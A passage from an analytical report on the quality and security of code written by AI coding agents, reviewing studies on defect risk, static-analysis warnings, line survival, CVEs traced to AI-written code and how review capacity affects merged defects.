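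Other results fit the older pattern less well. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's median pull request was more than nine times as long as the human one, but Claude Code's pull requests were reverted about as often. The comparison included only 267 of them, so their odds of being reverted could still have been up to 36% higher than for human ones. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits containing AI-written code were slightly more likely than human ones to need a follow-up fix, even though they changed fewer lines. Size therefore can't explain the extra fixes in that study.

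A few studies examine size among agents' changes only:

- *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that some agents introduced more static-analysis issues than others. The differences largely disappeared after the researchers divided by lines changed, so the agents with more issues were mainly those with longer changes.
- Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent pull requests from the same repository that touched the same number of files. One with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix. Ten times as many lines revised after the first submission raised the odds only 1.3 times. Both measure how much rework a change needed before merging, which is different from its size.
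- *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) examined 619 cases in which an agent had to build on an earlier agent's change. How much longer that change was than the developers' own version had no association with how hard the next task became. The outcome was difficulty, however, and not defects.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have modelled the risk of a defect against the size of a change separately for agents and people. That is the direct test of whether the older relationship carries over. A suitable model would be

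*log-odds(change needs a fix) = project + a × agent + b × log(lines) + c × agent × log(lines),*

where *agent* is 1 for an agent's change and 0 for a person's. The coefficient *b* measures how quickly risk rises with size for people, and *b + c* does the same for agents. If *a* and *c* are both zero, agents' changes are as risky as people's of the same length, and agents add risk only by making larger changes or more of them. If *a* is positive and *c* is zero, agents' changes are riskier by the same factor at every length. A positive *c* would mean that long agent changes are especially dangerous, perhaps because reviewers skim them. A negative one could mean that agents' long changes contain a lot of routine code.

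The model would also need to account for the purpose of each change and the month in which it was merged. It would need a lot of data, because a difference between two slopes is harder to detect than a difference between two averages. The 169 repaired pull requests in the main comparison of *Who Finishes the Job?* are probably too few. Xia and Miller's dataset looks large enough, with about 31,000 agent commits and 339,000 human ones, and it records which later commit changed each line.

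## Static analysis and survival of AI-written code

Bug tracing finds only the defects that someone later fixes. Researchers can judge a commit sooner by counting the static-analysis warnings it adds. They can also track how long each added line lasts before someone changes it. Studies of both kinds cover a lot of code, but a warning or a rewrite does not always mean a defect.

### Charging a commit with the warnings it adds

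A project-wide count of warnings, such as the one in the Cursor study, can't show which commit caused each warning. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* uses a before-and-after method that can. Suppose an agent adds three import lines to the top of `postage.py` in the invented web shop.

1. Run the analysis tools on the file as it was just before the commit. They give two warnings, an unused variable on line 40 and an overly broad error handler on line 71.
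2. Run the same tools on the file just after the commit. They now give three warnings: an unused import on line 2, the unused variable on line 43 and the error handler on line 74.
3. Pair up warnings that have the same rule and message on the same or a nearby line. The variable and the error handler pair up, because they only moved down three lines.
4. Charge the commit with any unpaired new warning on a line that it changed, in this case the import.
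5. Credit the commit with fixing any old warning that has no partner.

The pairing sometimes fails. If an agent renames an unused variable, the warning's message changes, so the method counts one fix and one new problem for the commit. Moving a function to another file can cause the same miscount for every warning in the function, because the method compares one file at a time. An agent can also cause a warning on a line it didn't change, for example by deleting a constant that the line still uses, and the method doesn't attribute that warning to anyone.

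### Nearly half a million issues, without a comparison

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* applies this method to 302,579 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars each. It covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, excluding tests and generated files. The commits added 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it, 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and judged 86% of them to be real.

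| Tool | Commits | Commits that added an issue | Issues added per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 |
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 |
| Gemini (Google) | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 |

About 91% of the commits added no issue that the tools could detect, while the rest added an average of 17.5 each. Correctness issues were even more concentrated, with 28,931 in 1,650 commits. More than four in five were references to something undefined. In librealsense, Intel's camera software, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined it. The script failed until a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. One missing definition can produce a warning everywhere the name appears, so there were probably far fewer mistakes than warnings.

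AI commits introduced 432,748 code smells but also fixed 439,817, though renamed variables and moved functions inflate both figures. They introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed. Most projects grow, and new code brings new warnings whoever writes it, so these net increases are less alarming than they sound.

The researchers then looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository and found that 22.7% were still there. The true share may be higher. They checked 99 of these classifications by hand, and the accuracy figures they give imply that 9 of the 54 issues classified as gone were still present, while 6 of the 45 classified as surviving were gone. If the same error rates hold throughout, about a third of the issues survived:

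*0.227 × (39 ÷ 45) + 0.773 × (9 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.33.*

Issues older than nine months survived about as often (22.8%) as those younger than three months (21.3%). If developers removed issues at a steady pace, the oldest would survive least often. Most removals therefore probably happen early, and the remaining issues tend to stay, although the older commits may come from a different mix of projects.

The study omits a human baseline because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. It also counts issues per commit without adjusting for the number of lines changed, so Claude may add more issues than Devin simply because its commits are longer. The study shows that AI tools add many warnings to public code, but it can't show that they add more than people would have added while writing the same amount.

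### Warnings per line, compared with people

Xia and Miller ran two scanners before and after each commit by agents and people in their 182 repositories, then divided the results by the number of relevant lines changed. Semgrep, which searches code for insecure patterns, found 1.14 times as many problems per line in agents' commits as in people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. The second scanner looked for outside packages with known vulnerabilities. Agents introduced those at 1.10 times the human rate, or 1.15 times for severe ones.

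This is a rate effect, and it multiplies the volume effect. If a project doubled its output by having agents write as much code as it already produced, its new Semgrep findings would rise to 2.14 times their former number, of which 0.14 would come from the higher rate. The confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.21 is probably too narrow, because the model allows each repository its own usual level of findings but assumes that the gap between agents and people is the same everywhere. The same study found that the effect of agents on rewriting varied widely between repositories, and their effect on findings may vary too.

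Kraishan searched added lines for eight types of insecure pattern, such as passwords written into the code, and reached a different result. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were much longer than people's, which could easily explain the higher figure. Per line, all the differences between agents and people were negligible. Kraishan's comparison ended in July 2025, and Codex wrote well over half of the agents' pull requests in it. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026 and cover a different mix of agents.

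A few extreme cases can also skew averages per pull request. The 1,210 agent pull requests in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, which has no human baseline, added 1,190 SonarQube issues, 233 of them in a single pull request by Cursor. Only 48 of the issues were bugs, though SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. The most common bug was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which makes a Python program crash when it reaches that line.

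These studies show that agents add many warnings, but the results conflict on whether agents add more per line than people do. The best-controlled comparison suggests a modest increase, which is larger for severe problems.

### How long agents' lines last

A line of code "survives" until somebody changes or deletes it. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected 111,969 pull requests by people and five AI agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules) from June to August 2025. They sampled 1,560 commits for each agent and 1,560 for people from the merged pull requests, then checked how many of the added lines were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks.

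Nearly half of the human commits still had all their lines after three days. Every agent did worse at all three intervals, but the gap was small. In random pairs of one human commit and one agent commit, the human commit kept the larger share of its lines only 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit did. Agents' commits also had more churn, which barely rose between three days and three weeks, so most of the rework happened soon after the commit.

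Some of this gap may come from the study's design. A longer commit is less likely to keep every line. The median pull request in this dataset had 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code. If each line had a 1% chance of changing within three weeks, a 60-line commit would survive intact 55% of the time and a 376-line commit 2%. The study also measures survival from the agent's first commit in the pull request rather than from the merge, so corrections during review can count as rework.

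Other researchers followed code for longer and found no such gap. They mostly used survival analysis, which gives a hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.83 means that at any moment, a surviving line written by an agent is 17% less likely to change than one written by a person.

| Study | Code followed | Period | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | First commits of merged pull requests | 3 days to 3 weeks | Kept all their lines less often, by a small margin |
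| *Will It Survive?* | 648,959 lines in 215 repositories | At least 5 months | Hazard ratio 0.83 if each pull request counts equally, 0.91 (not significant) if each line does |
| Xia and Miller | All lines added in 182 repositories | Up to 13 months | Hazard ratio 1.11 (not significant) |
| Kraishan | Later commits to the file each pull request changed most | 90 days | Fewer per changed line for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, about the same for Codex and Devin |

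*Will It Survive?* found that lines written by agents and by people changed at almost the same rate in the first two weeks (hazard ratio 1.01), which contradicts the idea that AI code is "disposable", merged quickly and soon rewritten. After 90 days, agents' lines changed less often than people's, with a ratio of 0.65. But projects merged most pull requests from agents other than Devin later in the year than the human ones. Comparing those agents with people only within the same repository and month gave a ratio of 0.96, with a wide margin of error.

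Claude Code's churn in Kraishan's data is low mostly because churn is measured per changed line and Claude Code's changes are larger. It had a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people, but its median change was 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Multiplying these medians gives about the same number of later commits per change, roughly 2.5 for Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

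Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), who also wrote *Will It Survive?*, reanalyzed the same code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to find out how much such results depend on method. They ran 88 versions of the analysis and also approximated the designs of five published studies. With a design like that of Popescu and colleagues, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 81.8% for Claude Code, 88.6% for Devin, 93.2% for Codex and 96.1% for Copilot. When they compared agents with people in the same repositories, only Copilot's code still differed from human code, and it lasted longer.

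That suggests the gap in the earlier study came largely from which repositories the agents were working in. The finding may not apply to small personal projects, though, because Rahman and colleagues studied only established ones. About three quarters of the Codex and Jules pull requests that Popescu and colleagues collected were in repositories with no stars.

Their results for Devin depend on the method of analysis. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and hardly any of those lines changed, so Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally and 1.19 when every pull request did. When the researchers treated each line as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses comparing Devin with people across repositories found that Devin's code changed sooner. Only 3 did after the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together. They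 found no difference within the same repositories, but only 31 repositories had code from both Devin and people, so this comparison could have detected only a gap of about threefold or more in either direction.

In 42 of 44 estimates for the other agents, mostly Copilot, agents' code lasted longer than people's, though many of these differences were not statistically significant. Overall, there is little evidence that established projects rewrite a larger share of agents' code than of people's, though the total amount of rewriting still grows with the volume of code.

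### Rework or ordinary iteration

Heavy churn predicted defects in human code, but that link may be weaker for agents, which can rewrite code with little effort. Generated files are an extreme case, because a build tool replaces the whole file whenever the project changes. *Will It Survive?* found that 50.3% of human lines changed during the study when it included generated files and copied libraries, and 30.1% when it excluded them. The difference reflects how often projects rebuild their files rather than how well people write code.

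Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code in data up to December 2025, which suggests that agents were not mostly regenerating their own work. In Xia and Miller's data, which extend to May 2026, agents accounted for nearly half of the changed lines. Regeneration may be becoming more common, but the studies also identify agents differently and use different units, commits and lines.

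Agents' changes to their own code give better evidence of iteration. Devin's came a median of 2.8 days after the merge. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these commits and found that 14 belonged to the original work. Of those 14, seven continued the same feature or fix, and seven were the next in a series of similar pull requests. Copilot usually changed its own code after about six weeks, and only 6 of its 20 sampled commits continued the original work. These samples are tiny, and more than half of the Copilot commits came from a single project. Still, they suggest that much of the rewriting in the first few days, when Popescu and colleagues found most of the churn, may be finishing the original work rather than repairing it.

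The purpose of each change matters more than the number of changes. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines were rewritten at a similar rate to people's overall, but more often to fix bugs and about half as often to change style or formatting.

Sorting changes by purpose is error-prone. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own data, the result depended on how they identified bug fixes. With keyword rules, bug fixes changed agents' lines at 0.68 times the rate for human-written lines. With labels from language models, the ratio was 1.37, closer to the 1.49 that Xia and Miller found for corrective changes of all kinds. Neither of Rahman and colleagues' ratios was statistically significant. The language models agreed with human labels much better than the keyword rules did, so the higher ratio is more credible. But after correcting for the models' errors, Rahman and colleagues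 estimated that bug fixes made up 24.8% of the commits that modified code from Copilot and the other supervised agents, 26.1% for Devin's code and 23.1% for people's code, with wide and overlapping margins.

Past churn still predicts future churn when agents write the code. In *Will It Survive?*, a simple model based on a file's size and recent changes ranked a file that developers later modified above one they left alone 78% of the time. A model based on the code itself did so 70% of the time. The paper did not test whether churn also predicts defects in these files, as it did in Windows. Testing this would require separating repairs from continued work, then checking whether agent-written files with heavy churn in one quarter need more bug fixes in the next. Until then, a team looking for early signs of trouble should count bug fixes to agents' code separately from other rewriting.

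## Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

Most static-analysis warnings never lead to an attack, so some researchers count vulnerabilities that people have reported and fixed. These counts reflect actual harm better than warnings do, but they are much smaller, and it is harder to establish who wrote the faulty code and when.

### Why vulnerabilities are harder to count than bugs

Users run into ordinary bugs and report them, but a vulnerability can stay hidden for years until an attacker or a security researcher looks for it. Counts of known vulnerabilities therefore reflect how hard people, and now AI systems, have searched. Vulnerabilities are also rare, and the study that traced Apache's by hand had only 68 from 17 years of history.

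The records also contain errors. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository described flaws that an AI had invented, yet they reached the US government's official database.

Tracing a real vulnerability to its origin is harder than tracing an ordinary bug, because many security fixes only add a missing check, and SZZ can't trace fixes that only add code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) warns that even V-SZZ, a variant built for vulnerabilities, struggles to find the commit that introduced one.

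An agent's name next to a CVE may also mean that the agent repaired the flaw. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches the commits cited in GitHub's reviewed security advisories for traces of agents, and treats them as part of the path from a fix to its public notice. It also cautions that a tool's name can match a person's; Claude and Devin, for example, are both first names.

### Labelling vulnerable code with a classifier

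Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to identify AI-written code from the code itself, without signatures, by combining five existing detectors of AI-written text. Their system labels a file AI-written if the strictest detector is more than 90% confident that it is. Otherwise, the system averages all five scores, counting the strictest one twice, and applies the label if the average is at least 0.53.

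The test used about 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010, before AI coding tools existed, and an equal number that 11 language models had written for the purpose. The system correctly classified 71.8% of the files as human-written or AI-written, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its precision was 71.6% and its recall was 72.2%.

They then ran it on every file change in GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories from January 2022 to mid-2025, and on more than 7,000 code changes that fixed a CVE, each with the vulnerable version and the patched one. If the vulnerable version looked AI-written, they attributed the flaw to AI.

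By this measure, people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities. Two types of weakness stood out for AI, with the detector attributing 50.7% of CWE-1236 cases and 43.1% of CWE-916 cases to it. Wang and colleagues describe these as badly escaped output and risky cryptography, but the official definitions are narrower. CWE-1236 covers programs that export users' text to a spreadsheet file without making it safe, so an entry starting with an equals sign can run as a formula. CWE-916 covers passwords stored with a scrambling method that is too quick to compute, which makes them easier to guess. Among the types of weakness most associated with AI, about 63% concerned input handling and encoding, and fewer than 10% concerned access control.

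The flaws labelled as AI's were about as severe as people's, but attackers could reach more of them over a network:

| | Labelled AI-written | Labelled human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Median severity (0 to 10) | 7.00 | 7.10 |
| Mean severity | 6.77 | 6.69 |
| Exploitable over a network | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Exploitable only with local access | 6.8% | 11.4% |

### What the classifier's errors do to these results

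The detector's accuracy figures imply that it mislabels about 29% of human-written files as AI-written. The test had equal numbers of human and AI files. For every 100 of each, the detector correctly labels about 72 AI files, and its precision of 71.6% means it also labels about 29 human files as AI-written.

The detector labelled fewer than 25% of the vulnerabilities, 25% of the Java files and 27% of the C files as AI-written. Because it mislabels 29% of human code as AI-written, it would have produced shares at least this high even if people had written all of the code.

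There is a standard correction for known error rates:

*true share = (labelled share − 0.286) ÷ (0.722 − 0.286)*

For TypeScript, where the detector labelled 45.4% of files as AI-written, the correction gives 39%. For Java it gives −7%, which is impossible. It also produces figures that are too high. Wang and colleagues report that AI's contribution to these projects was already 60% to 68% throughout 2022, and the correction raises that to 72% to 90%, although OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year. The detector's error rates on real code must therefore differ from those in the test. One likely reason is that the test used older code. Programmers in 2022 used automatic formatters and coding conventions that were much less common in 2010, so the detector may mistake their tidier code for AI-written code.

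Even if the error rates held, they would make real differences look smaller. Suppose AI writes 20% of the code and introduces vulnerabilities at twice the human rate, and so accounts for a third of them. The detector would label 37% of all code and 43% of vulnerable code as AI-written, so AI's rate would appear to be only about 1.3 times the human rate.

Detector errors that vary between languages can also create false differences between AI-written and human-written code. The detector labelled 45% of C# and TypeScript files as AI-written, but only 27% of C files. Web applications, which are often written in C# or TypeScript, tend to have input-handling flaws that attackers exploit over the internet, while C programs have more memory errors, many of which need local access to exploit. If the detector is biased towards labelling web code as AI-written, input-handling flaws and network attacks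 will appear more common in AI-written code, regardless of who wrote it. The finding on weakness types is plausible, because models learn common insecure patterns from public code, but this study is weak evidence for it.

The results by language and by date also conflict, and can hardly both be true of the same set of vulnerabilities. The AI-labelled share of introductions exceeded the AI-labelled share of fixes in every language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and up to 7.6 in C#. When the data are grouped by date, however, the share of fixes was 3 to 5 points higher during 2022 and remained higher for most of the following years.

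Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that AI-introduced defects persist longer when review is shallow, but they do not report how long any flaw lasted. They also acknowledge that they did not analyze the detector's errors in detail. Running the detector on vulnerabilities that entered the code before 2020 would be a simple check, because nearly every AI label there would be a mistake. The share of mistakes would show how far to trust its labels on later code.

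### Files that credit ChatGPT

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) identified AI-written code from programmers' own statements. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". After removing duplicates, documents and files in languages their tools could not handle, they had 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They scanned these with CodeQL, GitHub's static-analysis tool, and kept the alerts that correspond to a CWE type.

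The 7,117 files that remained after a last check for false matches contained 4,241 weakness instances of 77 types. All of these were in 861 files, which had about five each on average, and the other 87.9% of files had none. Python files had weaknesses about twice as often as JavaScript files, whichever tool had written them.

These findings come from static analysis, so they include the usual false alarms, and the attribution to AI is loose. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything below a comment crediting an AI tool as AI-written. If a student notes "regex from ChatGPT" above one line and then writes 200 lines unaided, all 200 count as ChatGPT's. The median distance between the comment and the first weakness was 43 lines, so people could have written many of the weaknesses themselves.

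The comparisons between tools are also doubtful. The paper reports one weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's. But its totals are 238 instances in 38,697 lines for Copilot and 2,468 in 565,991 for ChatGPT, or one per 163 lines and one per 229, which would make Copilot's rate the higher of the two.

The study is less relevant to agents than its size suggests. ChatGPT accounted for over 90% of the files, at a time when people copied code from a chat window into their projects. The data doesn't cover tools that edit a repository by themselves or make hundreds of changes a month. The study also has no matched set of human-written files, a comparison that Schreiber and Tippe leave to future work, so readers can't tell whether 12.1% of files with a weakness is high, low or normal. Laboratory tests have shown that models do write insecure code when the task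 invites it. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), scanners found no weakness in only 31% to 54% of first drafts from four Claude models. But these tests don't measure what reaches real projects.

### CVEs with an AI signature

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, starts from published vulnerabilities and works back to the commits behind them. Its name comes from "vibe coding", the practice of building software by instructing an AI and accepting most of what it writes. The lab describes the procedure on its Vibe Security Radar methods page:

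1. Load vulnerability notices from public databases, including the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisories.
2. Find the commit that fixed each vulnerability, from the links in the notice or by searching GitHub for its number.
3. Have a language model read the fix, describe the flaw and pick out the files that matter for security.
4. Trace the repaired lines in those files back to the commits that wrote them, as SZZ does.
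5. Search those commits for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as co-author trailers and bot email addresses.
6. Have the model judge whether each signed commit really introduced the flaw, and discard those that did not.

The last step removes many of SZZ's mistakes, though the lab warns that the model may still misjudge borderline cases.

The latest version of the dashboard, covering 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, lists 78 CVEs linked to AI tools out of 46,831 notices. Of those 78, 43 are critical or high in severity. The monthly count of AI-linked CVEs rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The total number of CVEs stayed at roughly 5,000 a month, so the AI-linked share grew from about 0.1% to 0.7%.

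Part of that growth comes from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people control through messaging apps. It accounts for five of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard. Two of its flaws were in code that looks sensible. In one, the program let in anyone whose display name matched an entry on the list of allowed users, though people can change their display names. In the other, a plugin set to accept only listed users accepted everybody if the list was empty. Both are failures of access control, which accounted for few of the AI-labelled flaws in Wang and colleagues' data. Ten cases are too few to settle which weaknesses are most common in agents' code, but they are a reason to doubt that agents' flaws are mostly careless handling of input.

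OpenClaw also gives the best indication of how many cases the radar misses. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the lab's researchers, said that the program had more than 300 advisories and seemed largely AI-written, but that the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20, or roughly one in 15, because most of the traces were gone. Zhao described the radar's overall count, then at 74, as a lower bound and not a ratio. The undercount could be smaller in projects that keep AI signatures, and it may differ between tools. Claude Code, which signs its commits by default, appears in eight of the ten latest cases, while Codex, which doesn't sign its commits, appears in none.

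The radar also misses flaws in closed-source software and any vulnerability without a public fix. Only 24% of the notices came with one.

### Is 78 a lot?

The 78 notices traced to AI-written code are 0.17% of all 46,831 notices. They are 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 notices with a known fix, which is a fairer comparison because the radar can't trace the others. Horikawa and colleagues found that agents signed about 6% of commits in established repositories over a similar period. The gap between 0.7% and 6% doesn't by itself establish that agents' code is eight or nine times safer than people's.

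That would be wrong, because most vulnerabilities that come to light in a given year entered the code earlier. If agents wrote 6% of this year's commits at the same risk as people, they would be responsible for 6% of the vulnerabilities introduced this year, but for a much smaller share of those disclosed this year. Suppose that a tenth of the vulnerabilities disclosed during the radar's eleven months came from code written in the same period. Agents' expected share of disclosures would then be

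*0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6%,*

about what the radar found. If the true proportion of recent code is 5%, agents look riskier than people, and if it is 20%, they look safer. Nobody has measured it for these notices. The 0.7% is therefore compatible with agents being somewhat better, somewhat worse or no different.

Because of the delay, the count will also keep rising for years even if agents improve, as people find the flaws in code that agents wrote in 2025 and 2026. A growing volume of agent code would raise the radar's monthly count even if the vulnerability rate stayed constant.

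### Security warnings per line in logged sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a rate. The researchers collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had installed a tool that logs their conversations with agents and records who wrote each committed line, so they didn't have to guess authorship from style or rely on signatures. They ran Semgrep, the scanner that Xia and Miller also used, before and after each commit and counted the new findings.

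| Type of session | Share of sessions | Findings per 1,000 committed lines | Lines per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote at least 99% of the code | 41.1% | 0.47 | about 2,100 |
| Agent and person both wrote code | 33.9% | 0.15 | about 6,700 |
| Person wrote all of it | 25.0% | 0.12 | about 8,300 |

Code from sessions in which the agent wrote virtually everything had nearly four times as many scanner warnings per line as code that people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues call these warnings vulnerabilities, but nobody has confirmed them.

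Xia and Miller found a ratio of only 1.14 with the same scanner. They compared agents with people in the same repositories, which removes differences between projects. Those differences may explain most of the gap. Developers probably leave everything to the agent more often in new personal projects, and a new web application has more places where a scanner can flag a problem than a mature library does.

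Agents wrote part of the code in the middle row. That code still had hardly more findings than code people wrote themselves. If agents' lines were nearly four times as risky wherever they appeared, mixed sessions would probably have clearly more findings. Developers who take part in the writing may catch the agent's mistakes, or they may be more skilled or work on safer code. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% in mixed ones, and Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

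That matters for velocity because developers can produce the most code with the least attention in hands-off sessions. The share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. However, the participants are volunteers and early adopters, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

### Why disclosures doubled in 2026

The number of new CVEs more than doubled in 2026, the same year in which agents took over a large part of coding. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports about 48,150 for all of 2025 and 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Greig (2026), citing Google's data, reports that the monthly count rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Agents' share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September. These trends alone do not show that AI-written code caused the increase in CVEs.

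But the number of disclosures depends on how many vulnerabilities exist and on what share of them searchers find:

*disclosed this year = hidden vulnerabilities × share found this year*

If a large program has 1,000 hidden vulnerabilities, its developers add 50 a year, and researchers find 5% a year, then researchers disclose 50 a year and the total stays level. If AI tools then doubled the share found to 10%, disclosures would jump to 100 in the first year, although the program would be no worse than before. They would jump to 100 even if developers had halved the number of vulnerabilities they add. With 50 new vulnerabilities a year, researchers would still find about 80 in the sixth year, because the stock of old ones shrinks slowly.

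Several kinds of evidence suggest that better searching and reporting explain most of the rise:

- **Reporting.** Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that CVEs from January to April were 46% above the forecast, and attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had begun publishing far more of them. Gamblin states outright that software had not suddenly become less secure.
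- **Old code.** VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found large increases at long-established suppliers. Apache, which takes part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing for finding vulnerabilities with AI, published over 170% more CVEs. People wrote most of that code long before agents existed.
- **Searchers' own accounts.** Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes a majority of the increase to AI-assisted searching, as Cornelißen reports.

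None of these directly measures the effect of AI searching. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's programme with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest of Bressers's majority would have to come from many researchers and companies, whose CVE records may not mention the tools they used. Gamblin's analysis stops in April. Since then, the monthly rate of new CVEs has more than doubled, and by mid-November the total was about 50% above the revised full-year forecast of 65,632.

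The radar's data give a rough estimate of how many CVEs AI-written code could have added. If the radar detected only one in 15 AI-introduced CVEs across all projects, as it seems to for OpenClaw, its 35 cases in March would imply a total of about 525. That is a tenth of that month's CVEs and less than a tenth of the rise in the monthly count between January and August. Agents have written more code since March, so their contribution has probably grown, but it would have had to grow about tenfold by August to account for the whole rise.

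Counts of exploited vulnerabilities depend less on how many CVEs researchers file, but they too can rise without an increase in flaws. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the increase mainly to attackers turning known flaws into working attacks faster, possibly with AI's help.

Searches for vulnerabilities that focus on either human-written or AI-written code can also distort a comparison of agents with people, in either direction. AI systems that search Apache or Firefox find flaws that people wrote, which raises the human count. Researchers who suspect that a popular new program is mostly AI-written, as many did with OpenClaw, find flaws that agents wrote, which raises the agent count.

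### What a true rate would need

To compare agents with people, researchers would have to calculate the same ratio for each:

*vulnerability rate = confirmed vulnerabilities introduced in a period ÷ code written in that period*

Comparing vulnerability rates in AI-written and human-written code requires a numerator of confirmed flaws, dated by when they entered the code rather than when a CVE appeared. The denominator must be the amount of code each group wrote in the same projects over the same months, measured in both lines and changes, since the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Both groups' code must also have had the same time and effort spent on finding its flaws. None of the studies above meets all these conditions. Wang and colleagues do not know who wrote the code, Schreiber and Tippe have no human code for comparison, the radar has no denominator, and Baumann and colleagues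 have a denominator but only unconfirmed warnings.

Researchers could avoid the uneven searching with an audit, in which they choose the projects first and then examine all of them equally closely, instead of waiting for CVEs. To choose the agent-written projects, they could use the method in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), which selects repositories whose first commit carries the signature of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from instructions, and then measures the agents' share of commits and lines. They would need to examine a matched set of human-written applications in the same way, preferably without knowing which were which. AI systems that can search code for flaws now make such an audit much easier, although one built on the model that wrote the code might overlook the same mistakes.

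The other obstacle is the small number of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that agents' code has 1.5 times the vulnerability rate of human code, a study would need about 190 confirmed vulnerabilities if agents and people had written equal amounts of code, and about 850 if agents had written only 6% of it. In nearly eleven months of searching public software, the radar confirmed 78 vulnerabilities from agents, and it did not count those from people in the same projects.

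## Review records: how agent changes are checked

Agents increase the number of changes in a project without adding reviewers. If changes arrive faster than people can check them, reviewers must skim, approve without reading or let a queue build up. Skimming and approving without reading let more defects through, even if agents' code is no worse than people's. This is the most likely way for speed itself to raise the defect rate.

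### How a shortage of reviewing time lets defects through

The number of defects that reach the main copy depends on the reviewers as well as on the code:

*defects merged = changes submitted × chance that a change is defective × share of defects that reviewers miss*

The invented project went from 100 changes of 20 lines a month to 400 changes of 60 lines, which raised its monthly total from 2,000 lines to 24,000. A team with 50 hours a month for review used to have plenty of time, but must now read 480 lines an hour. If 15% of the submitted changes are defective, and reviewers miss 40% of the defects when they read slowly and 70% at the new speed, they let 42 defects through each month instead of the 24 they would miss with enough time. The defect rate per merged change rises from 6% to 10.5%, although the submitted code is no worse.

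Reading time depends more on the number of lines than on the number of changes. If the agents had kept each change to 20 lines, the same team could have read all 400 changes at a comfortable 160 lines an hour.

### Older findings on review speed and coverage

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers who followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers record and review their own work. Developers who reviewed faster found a significantly smaller share of the defects, even after adjusting for ability. At the recommended 200 lines an hour or less, they found more than half of the defects but still missed many. These developers were checking their own programs, so a maintainer who reads an agent's change to an unfamiliar module may need longer to do as well.

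McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, looked for an effect on defects in three large open-source projects. They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one each of the graphics and imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. For each component, they counted the defects fixed in the six months after release and adjusted for factors such as size, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors.

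Components with a larger share of reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.1, the counts in the paper imply that 11% of fully reviewed components had a later defect, compared with 35% of the others. But review coverage did not improve the model for that release once the other factors were included.

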